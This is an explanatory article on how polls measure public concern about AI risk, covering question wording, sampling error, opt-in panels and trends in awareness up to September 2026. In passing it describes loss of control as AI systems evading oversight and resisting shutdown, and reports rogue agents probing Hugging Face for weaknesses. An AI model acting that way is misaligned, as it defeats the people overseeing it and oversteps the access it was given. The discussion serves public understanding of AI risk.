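# Public concern about AI risk: what surveys find and whether it is too low

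## What surveys about AI risk measure

Public concern about AI risk is the worry about harm from artificial intelligence that people outside the field report. Pollsters have measured it in several ways, and the results are hard to reconcile. In September 2026, 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few months earlier, 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) in the magazine The Argument.

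These figures conflict less than they seem to. They come from different questions, about different states of mind, put to different samples of people.

### The risks that pollsters ask about

"AI risk" in a questionnaire can mean anything from job loss to human extinction. Job loss is the most familiar of these risks, and it occurs when employers hand work to AI faster than the people who did it can find other work. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Another risk is misinformation, which does harm when people use AI to produce convincing falsehoods cheaply and in bulk, or when someone acts on a chatbot's wrong answer.

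Misuse covers deliberate harm, such as criminals using AI to break into computer systems or terrorists using it to get help with a biological or chemical weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human wishes and nobody can stop it. Systems would have to become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down for this to happen, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. The experts behind the report disagree widely about how likely this is.

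Extinction is more a possible result of the other dangers than a separate mechanism. It could follow from loss of control or from misuse. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, included engineered bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics in a list of possible routes to disaster. A person who fears for human survival may therefore be thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of Americans said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents.

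For years extinction risk from AI was mostly a subject for a small group of philosophers and computer scientists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to more readers in 2014, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let the general public try a capable AI system. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the organisers wanted to open up discussion because they felt that people found it difficult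 to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The press release also cites an earlier poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future.

### Five measures

Awareness means thinking of AI as a possible cause of catastrophe without being prompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of such dangers, measures it by asking Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count.

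A probability estimate is the chance a person gives to a stated outcome. Even with numerical answers, the result depends on how they are summarized. *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), by Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities, describes an earlier American survey about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common estimate was about 1 percent, while the median, with half the answers above it and half below, was around 15 percent. Either figure could be reported as the typical American's view.

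Concern is the worry a person reports about a named risk. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and offered four answers from "very" to "not concerned at all". Roser (2026), in the Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, restates the 73 percent as a belief that there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but the question doesn't measure how large people think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can both answer "very concerned".

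Priority, which pollsters also call salience, is how high a person ranks AI among issues competing for votes, attention or money. Because the ranking is relative, a jump in food prices can push AI down the list even if nobody has become less worried about it.

Support for action means backing a particular policy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Such answers depend heavily on which drawbacks the question mentions. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68 percent of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43 percent did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, slower development, though many respondents may have seen that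 as a benefit.

A person can express concern about AI risk in answer to one survey question and leave AI out of her answer to another without contradicting herself. Suppose Ruth, a school secretary in Ohio, is asked to name three things that could wipe out humanity. She writes nuclear war, climate change and a new virus, so she counts as unaware of the risk from AI. Asked for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, she thinks for a moment and says 5 percent. She says she is somewhat concerned, since 5 percent is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. She supports safety standards, but her two top issues are grocery prices and her mother's care home. Ruth belongs to both the 73 percent who are concerned about human survival and the 94 percent who leave AI off their list of top issues.

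Pollsters can also unintentionally mix several measures in one question. When Rethink Priorities put the 2023 extinction statement to Americans, 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. It then asked a new sample the same question and had them explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that, among those who disagreed, 36 percent said other priorities mattered more, 23 percent denied that AI would cause extinction, and about 22 percent said AI was not a threat yet. One person who wrote "It's not nuclear war bad" was ranking AI below nuclear war, and might still think the danger from AI is quite high. The 59 percent figure is just as hard to interpret, because people can agree that AI belongs in a list of global priorities without having a definite view of how likely extinction is.

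### Samples, weights and margins of error

National polls usually survey between one thousand and a few thousand people. In a probability sample, these people are selected at random, and everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. *What polling does — and doesn't — tell us* (Santhanam, 2022) compares sampling to judging a pot of soup by a spoonful, which works if the soup has been stirred. Random selection serves the same purpose as stirring. Quinnipiac dials randomly generated telephone numbers. Pew and several other organisations write to random home addresses and invite people to join a standing panel, whose members then answer surveys online.

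Random selection makes it possible to calculate how far chance alone could have thrown the result off. For a share $p$ among $n$ people drawn purely at random, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ at one half and 1,067 people, the margin of error is 3 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. The margin is much larger for small groups, about 8 points for 160 people, as Pew Research Center explains in *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. Many apparent differences between, say, young men and young women in an AI poll are therefore just noise.

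Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. If people under 30 make up 20 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the sample, each of their answers counts double. Weighting widens the margin of error because the result depends more heavily on some respondents than on others. In June 2026, AP-NORC (2026), a partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey centre, interviewed 3,040 adults. The formula for a purely random sample of that size gives a margin of 1.8 points, but the pollsters reported 2.8, about the margin for a purely random sample of 1,225 people.

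Even a correctly calculated margin of error covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for errors caused by misleading questions or by missing people who refuse to take part or whom the pollster cannot reach. Election polls can be checked against the results, but there is no such check for questions about AI and extinction. Morris calculates in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* that about 23 percent of 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5 percent expected from chance alone.

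People join opt-in panels by signing up, often through an advertisement and usually for a small reward. These panels are cheap and quick, and a good deal of the published polling on AI uses them. Weighting can make such a sample match the country on age, sex, education and past vote, but it cannot remove differences in opinion between 25-year-olds who sign up for paid surveys and those who do not. An ordinary margin of error does not apply either, because it assumes a random sample. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that calls it "misleading" to report one for an opt-in sample. Many pollsters do so anyway. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels in June 2026, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives a margin of 4.2 percent.

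To compare sampling methods, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples in 2021, almost 30,000 adults in all, and weighted all six the same way. It then checked 28 of the results against government records and large official surveys. The probability panels were off by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. But the probability panels attract civic-minded people, and all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points.

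Roser left opt-in polls out of the Our World in Data comparison and cites an "appalling example" of their errors. In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked the same question, word for word, on its probability panel the next month and got 3 percent. In *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), Pew blames "bogus respondents", who click through a survey for the reward and tend to say yes to everything. In one of Pew's own experiments, 12 percent of the under-30s in an opt-in sample said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

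Bogus respondents who say yes to everything can make a rare opinion look common. If 3 percent of sincere respondents agree with a statement, about 18 percent of the sample must be bogus for agreement to reach 20 percent. In Pew's 2021 comparison, a similar share of under-30s in the opt-in samples, 15 percent, said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. A common opinion is distorted much less, since 18 percent of bogus respondents would raise a true figure of 50 percent to 59. An opt-in poll in which half the public worries about AI is therefore roughly believable, but one in which a tenth of young people hold some startling belief about it may reflect little besides careless clicking.

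A newer worry is that chatbots write some survey responses. Both the Existential Risk Observatory and Elsey and Moss used the company Prolific's panel for their surveys. Researchers funded by Prolific found likely machine-written text in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and in around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The political scientist Sean Westwood told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), that nobody outside the company can verify these results because Prolific has not shared its detection tool. Langer cites two other studies from 2026 that put the share on Prolific at 4.4 and 6 percent. Even a few percent of machine-written responses matters for questions on which only about a tenth of people mention AI.

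### Why naming the danger raises the number

After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five, 58 percent chose it. When voters had to name an issue themselves, 35 percent said the economy, and 43 percent gave an answer that was not on the list. A list reminds people of issues they care about but had not thought of, and it steers them away from issues the pollster left off.

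People seem more likely to name AI as a danger when a survey lists it than when they write their own answers. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked about 1,450 British adults to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, and they estimate that 9 percent of the public would mention AI. In 2023, the polling company YouGov had given Britons a list of dangers and let them pick up to three, and about 17 percent picked robots or AI. The polls were a year apart and used different panels, so the comparison is loose. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58 percent in the written answers and 38 percent on the list. Elsey and Moss attribute part of that gap to the number of answers people gave, since nearly everyone who wrote answers gave three, while people choosing from the list seem to have picked about two. Fewer picks should have lowered the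 figure for AI as well, but it was nearly twice as high on the list.

Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons why people may select AI from a list of possible causes of extinction but not name it unprompted, and they call both speculative. People may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible when it is mentioned. Or they may have thought of it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on the list suggested that it was an acceptable answer. The difference matters to anyone who wants more people to name AI unprompted, since news about AI would help in the first case and knowing that respected people share the concern would help in the second.

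A direct question about AI prompts respondents more than a list of dangers does, because it names only one. If it asks them to agree or disagree with a statement, it is also prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes when one has no opinion or finds the question confusing. According to Pew's guide, this bias is strongest among less educated and less informed respondents, and a great many people are probably less informed about the long-run dangers of AI. Closed questions on a topic also make people much more likely to bring it up in a later open question, so a pollster who wants to measure awareness has to ask respondents to name dangers before mentioning AI.

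## Awareness: how many people name AI as a threat unprompted

In five surveys since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked adults living in the United States to list, in their own words, three possible causes of human extinction from most to least probable. Naming AI third counts as much as naming it first. Each survey covers about 300 fluent English speakers recruited through Prolific.

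In August 2026, 34 percent of them named AI, five times the share in the first survey. But in a Quinnipiac University poll a month later, 73 percent said they were concerned about AI and human survival.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error | Change from previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.4 | +5 (±4.5) |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | +3 (±5.3) |
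| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | +9 (±6.3) |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | +10 (±7.2) |

The margins of error here are calculated for a purely random sample of 300 people, or 350 for April 2023, for which the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a slightly larger sample.

### Is the rise real?

The figures for December 2025 and August 2026 each have a sampling error of their own, so the margin for the difference between them is larger than the margin for either one:

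$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times 0.76}{300}+\frac{0.34\times 0.66}{300}}\approx 0.072$$

The rise of 10 points could therefore be anything from about 3 to 17. If awareness had not changed, two such surveys would differ by 10 points or more only about 7 times in 1,000. The rise from 15 to 24 percent is also larger than chance would likely produce, and the rise after ChatGPT's release just about is. The change between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be chance.

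The Existential Risk Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is rising faster than in the previous two years. Awareness rose by about 1.25 points a month between the last two surveys, compared with 0.45 points a month between the two before. But the difference of 0.8 points a month has a margin of error of about 1.1, so the surveys are only weak evidence that the rise sped up, though they are good evidence that awareness rose in 2026.

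All of this assumes random samples, but Prolific's users are not a random sample. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, which describes its first study, warned that they are "quite liberal and quite educated" and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. An unrepresentative panel distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure, because a constant bias shifts every survey in the same direction. The trend can still mislead if the panel changes. For example, people who take paid surveys may have come across AI at work more than other Americans have, and that gap may be growing.

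Careless answers are another problem. The August post says that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other, so it doesn't treat the 34 percent as very meaningful by itself. Carelessness probably distorts this question less than a yes-or-no question, since someone in a hurry has to type something and has no particular reason to type "AI". Answers written by chatbots could distort the figure more, because a chatbot asked how humanity might end may well include AI. Suppose chatbots wrote none of the answers in December and 5 percent of them in August, and always named AI. The figure would have risen from 24 to about 28 percent without anyone changing their mind. Even this pessimistic assumption would explain less than half of the actual rise.

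It is less clear how long the rise will last. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI agents caused it, and answers to this kind of question change with the news. In YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries*, the share of Britons who picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose from 43 percent in January 2022 to 61 percent after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the shares for other causes barely changed. In its first study, the Observatory asked its question before and after showing people one article or video about extinction risk from AI. On average, 40 percent of participants either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. They answered minutes after seeing the item, so the experiment doesn't show how many would still have named AI a month later.

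### What other surveys find

The British survey by Elsey and Moss, in which 9 percent named AI, ran from July 31 to August 2, 2024, and used nearly the same open question. Unlike the Observatory in its early surveys, the researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and people then checked the sorting.

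YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the closest American equivalent with a fixed list of answers. YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens from its opt-in panel on August 14–16, 2025, to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from eleven. They could also answer "other" or "don't know."

| Cause | Britain, open question, 2024 | United States, closed list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 34% |
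| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 26% |
| Asteroids (in Britain, all cosmic events) | 25% | 22% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 16% |

The same four dangers come ahead of AI in both columns. The percentages are less comparable because the countries, years and panels differ. Even within one country, the percentage depends a good deal on who runs the survey. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives an Observatory figure of 19 percent for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, alongside the 15 percent for the United States. That is twice what Rethink Priorities found in Britain. Weighting and the Observatory's rule that "computers" counts as AI may explain some of the gap, but they probably wouldn't double the figure. Comparing one organisation's surveys over time is safer than treating any one of them as the share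 of the public that is aware.

In Britain, more people chose AI from a list than wrote it down themselves. In the United States, by contrast, 16 percent chose AI from YouGov's list in August 2025, and 24 percent named it in the Observatory's open question that December. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a questionnaire about religion and the end of the world, offered the same list six weeks after the August survey, and 12 percent chose AI. That drop is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

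Part of the American gap arises because the surveys collect different numbers of answers per person. People who picked anything from YouGov's list picked about 2.3 causes on average, while the Observatory asks for three. If YouGov's respondents had all picked three, in the same proportions, AI would have reached roughly 21 percent in August and 15 percent in September. The rest of the gap may reflect growing awareness during the autumn, or Prolific panelists who think about AI more than most Americans do. The Observatory's figures are probably somewhat high for the country.

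The format of the question matters even more when respondents have to choose a single cause or can choose as many as they like. Three surveys from April 2023 show how much:

- 4 percent of Americans chose AI when Rethink Priorities had them pick the single most likely cause of extinction from a short list.
- 12 percent named it among three causes in the Observatory's open question.
- 44 percent called it very or somewhat likely to cause extinction when YouGov had them rate each of several causes separately.

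All three can be accurate even if nobody changed their mind. A person can think that AI is somewhat likely to end humanity and that nuclear war is more likely. YouGov also set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future.

Embarrassment might also keep people from naming AI unprompted. Rethink Priorities tested something close to this in its 2023 poll. It asked Americans to guess how many others thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. People who hide an unusual opinion may still assume that others share it. The average guess was 18 percent and the median was 13 percent, while 9 percent said they held this view themselves. A little self-censorship could explain the gap, but people may instead overestimate how worried others are.

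### Who counts as aware

The Observatory's coding rule can count people as unaware even when they know about the risk. Ruth, the school secretary, wrote down nuclear war, climate change and a new virus. If she had read several articles about extinction risk from AI, took them seriously, and would have put AI fourth, she would still count as unaware. A commenter raised this objection to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and the author replied that such people must be very rare, because most people find human extinction almost absurd and few have three other serious candidates in mind.

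In the British survey, about 90 percent of people filled the three spaces with three different kinds of cause. But many of those answers may be filler, and someone who writes "asteroid" to complete the list probably wasn't thinking hard about AI. Other dangers may also crowd out AI. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 12 percent of Republicans picked climate change, which left Republicans with more room for other answers, and 18 percent of them picked AI compared with 12 percent of Democrats. Rethink Priorities offers the same explanation for a similar pattern among voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party. But even if crowding out is real, a 44-point gap on climate change moved the AI figure by only about 6 points. The author's reply seems roughly right, and the rule misses some people like Ruth but not most of the aware public.

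Suppose a respondent named Daniel writes "robots" because he grew up watching *The Terminator*. He rightly counts as aware, because it doesn't matter where he got the idea. But his answer reveals little about what he understands, since he may picture metal soldiers rather than software that evades its operators. If he was joking, counting him is a mistake. As a rough guide to how common such jokes are, 3 percent picked a zombie apocalypse from YouGov's list and 2 percent picked an alien invasion. Joking at that rate couldn't account for most of the people who choose AI.

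Priya ranks "AI" third and thinks the chance is one in a million. She is aware of the threat too, but has less reason to worry than Ruth, who put the chance at 5 percent. The Observatory's ranking shows only that Priya considers AI likelier than the threats she left out. Some of the quarter of Americans who named AI could be like her. One commenter thought that figure meant the work of raising awareness was nearly done, which may be true if awareness only means naming AI.

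Asking people for a probability doesn't reliably show whether they see AI as a threat. In the first study, before seeing any article or video, 500 American and Dutch participants gave an average chance of 13.5 percent that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Yet only about 7 percent of the Americans and 11 percent of the Dutch had named AI as one of their three causes of extinction. According to the Observatory, many people will give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they don't see AI as an extinction risk. It adds that unprompted mentions and probability estimates have usually moved in the same direction over time.

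### Having heard about AI and its risks

A more direct approach would be to ask people whether they have heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but pollsters seem to do this rarely and ask about AI in general instead. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults on a probability panel in June and July 2026. It found that 23 percent had heard, read or seen a great deal about AI, 20 percent a lot, 34 percent a moderate amount, 19 percent a little and 5 percent nothing. Almost everyone has heard of AI, then, but a person could hear a great deal about it through chatbot advertisements and worries about homework without hearing the extinction argument.

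In the Annenberg survey, the share who had heard a great deal or a lot about AI was 45 percent in February and March and 43 percent in the summer. It didn't grow over a period that covers much of the Observatory's latest rise, so more talk about AI in general is unlikely to explain that rise. People may have been hearing different things about AI, or most of the rise may have come after the Annenberg interviews ended on July 19.

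Self-rated understanding is no better a measure of awareness. In August 2025, 55 percent of Americans told YouGov that they understood "the issues surrounding artificial intelligence" a great deal or a fair amount, but they could have been thinking of job losses, copyright or electricity bills.

Another way to measure awareness is to bring up AI and see whether people think of extinction. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* did this in Britain in the week of the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. When AI came up, 18 percent thought first of the risk to humanity's survival, while 50 percent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. Those figures had hardly changed since an earlier poll, despite the summit's apocalyptic headlines. The 18 percent is twice the share of Britons who named AI as a cause of extinction the following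 summer. The difference is not surprising, because people asked about extinction may think of nuclear war or climate change before AI.

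## Concern: how many people say they are worried, and how wording changes the answer

At most about a third of Americans mention AI unprompted when they list ways humanity could end. When a question names AI, far more say it worries them. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 38 percent of adults very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

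In polls since 2023, between 36 and about 76 percent of Americans have expressed worry about AI risk. Much of that range comes from differences in question wording rather than changes in opinion.

### Four polls in two weeks

Quinnipiac's poll was the last of four national polls on AI published in the second half of September 2026. Public First, a London polling firm, ran the earliest one for Politico, questioning 2,064 adults online on September 13–15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The word "could" leaves some doubt about what the 17 percent meant, because someone can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, as a nuclear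 war could, and still expect that it won't.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's figure was lower, at 33 percent, but its question made people choose whether autonomous agents or people using AI to do harm concerned them more, so someone who feared both could pick only one.

YouGov ran the remaining poll for The Economist on September 18–21. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Using the party shares from YouGov's spring weighting, that is about 42 percent of the country. This is only slightly more than the 38 percent who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival, which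 is a little surprising because the risks of AI also include lost jobs and fake videos.

In Quinnipiac's poll, only 24 percent of people had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none. But about half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful.

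Quinnipiac found that 91 percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and only 9 percent opposed making companies meet independent safety standards. In the same poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48 percent said that AI was good enough and development should pause, and 31 percent wanted it to continue for its benefits. Fewer people seem to support stopping when they can choose to slow down instead. CBS also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

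### Has concern risen?

The longest series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov first asked 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development (YouGov, 2023). It repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023), in March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and with 1,099 adult citizens in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that asked about the same possibility.

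| Survey | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Over these three years, concern fell and then returned to where it began. The dip is probably real, because two separate surveys found it. The recovery between March and June 2025 is less certain. If the March and June surveys each had a margin of error of about 4 points, the margin for the difference between them is 5.7 points, just under the 6-point rise in concern. These margins are only a rough guide for an opt-in panel. But other opinions about AI became more negative at the same time. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent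 in June 2025, and was still 46 percent the following spring.

Concern may be higher than it was in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals are now concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023. The share of conservatives who are concerned has hardly changed, at 44 percent. If moderates fall between the two groups, the national figure is around half.

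Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 37 percent were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. The share rose to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed within 2 points of that since. It was 52 percent again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. From 2021 to 2026, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 percent to 9 percent.

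The jump between 2022 and 2023 fits the arrival of ChatGPT. Some of the change since 2021 could also come from the question's wording. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that mentioned recognising speech or pictures. That may have made AI sound less threatening than it does now.

People may have kept getting more worried after 2023 even though responses to Pew's question stayed flat. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened now would give the same answer both times. On the same panel, the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, while the balance of concern and excitement barely changed.

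YouGov's figure for concern barely changed between 2023 and the spring of 2026, while unprompted awareness rose. The most likely explanation is that many of the people who said they were concerned in 2023 had not thought about the danger until YouGov raised it. By then, news about AI had brought the danger to mind for more of them, but it had not made many more people say they were concerned when asked.

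### What the news of September can explain

The September polls followed an unusual run of news. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies said publicly that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was greater than one in ten. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered it. By mid-September, Elon Musk and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had called for slower development.

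AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were also in the news for doing things nobody wanted. On September 16, The Express Tribune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac began its release by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents.

It would be natural to conclude that the news frightened people, and it may well have frightened some. But several of the opinions in the September polls were already common before Coxon resigned:

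- In May, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast, and only 2 percent said too slowly. In September, 77 percent told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop.
- In March, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September it was 53 percent.
- In October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News found 53 percent who thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent who thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI.

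Awareness had also risen by August, so the September resignations can't explain that rise, although earlier reports about rogue agents might. The most useful comparison would be an earlier result for Quinnipiac's question about human survival, but Quinnipiac's release doesn't include one.

Politico, CBS and Quinnipiac all published polls on AI within about two weeks, presumably partly because of the news. This timing adds to the impression that worry has suddenly surged, even if each pollster would have got much the same answers in July.

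To measure the effect of the news, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question before and after it, and ideally compare those who had heard about the resignations with those who hadn't. That comparison would still be imperfect, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it. The evidence so far suggests that the September news increased already widespread concern, possibly more among liberals than conservatives, but the size of the increase is hard to estimate.

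### "Could" and "will"

In the spring of 2026, 45 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In September, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI and human survival. Much of the 28-point gap probably comes from differences between the questions rather than from a rise in concern.

YouGov lets people answer "not sure", and 18 percent did. Almost everyone in Quinnipiac's poll gave one of the four levels of concern. Excluding unsure respondents from both polls changes the figures to 54 and 74 percent and narrows the gap to 20 points.

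The wording may account for much of the rest. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is a very low bar, while YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. A person can worry that AI might become a threat and still be fairly confident that people would deal with it in time. Answers to differently worded questions were already about 30 points apart in 2023, before the events of 2026. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on an August YouGov survey of registered voters, reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race, 46 percent said they were concerned in April and 43 percent in November.

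The same pattern holds for most questions about AI and human survival:

| What people said about AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It could someday threaten the existence of the human race | August 2023 | about 76% |
| Concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| Likely that it would destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% |
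| Concerned that it will cause the end of the human race | March–April 2026 | 45% |

The polls also differ in other ways, and the order doesn't always hold. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent expected extinction, about half of Yahoo's figure for the chance that AI would "destroy humanity". Perhaps some people take destroying humanity to include ruining human life without ending it.

### Middle answers, labels and question order

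Offering a middle answer also changes the result. In Pew's 2026 survey, 52 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent said they were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac's March question about harm and good had no such middle answer, and 55 percent picked the negative side while 34 percent picked the good side. The two questions are about different things, so this isn't a clean test, but since the negative shares are nearly the same, a middle answer seems to attract mostly people who would otherwise lean towards optimism. A headline that only one American in ten is excited about AI would therefore make the public sound gloomier than it is.

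The setting a question describes can even reverse the balance between concern and optimism. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about the use of AI in science and technology. 45 percent agreed that it would make life better for the average person, and 35 percent agreed that it would make life worse. Perhaps people were thinking of new medicines rather than their children using chatbots for homework. Still, 70 percent thought this use of AI would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52 percent thought it would have valuable ones.

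Replacing "AI" with "a technology" makes little difference. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race, and 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned. A month later, 45 percent said the same about AI. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, the answers are inconsistent, because AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end humanity should be at least as concerned that some technology will.

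YouGov found a much larger inconsistency of this kind in its second survey of April 2023. Before naming any cause, it asked 1,000 adult citizens how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66 percent said the same about nuclear weapons ending the human race. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Naming a vivid cause gives people something to picture, which seems to raise their concern. The figure for AI was 46 percent, only slightly above the 43 percent for extinction in general.

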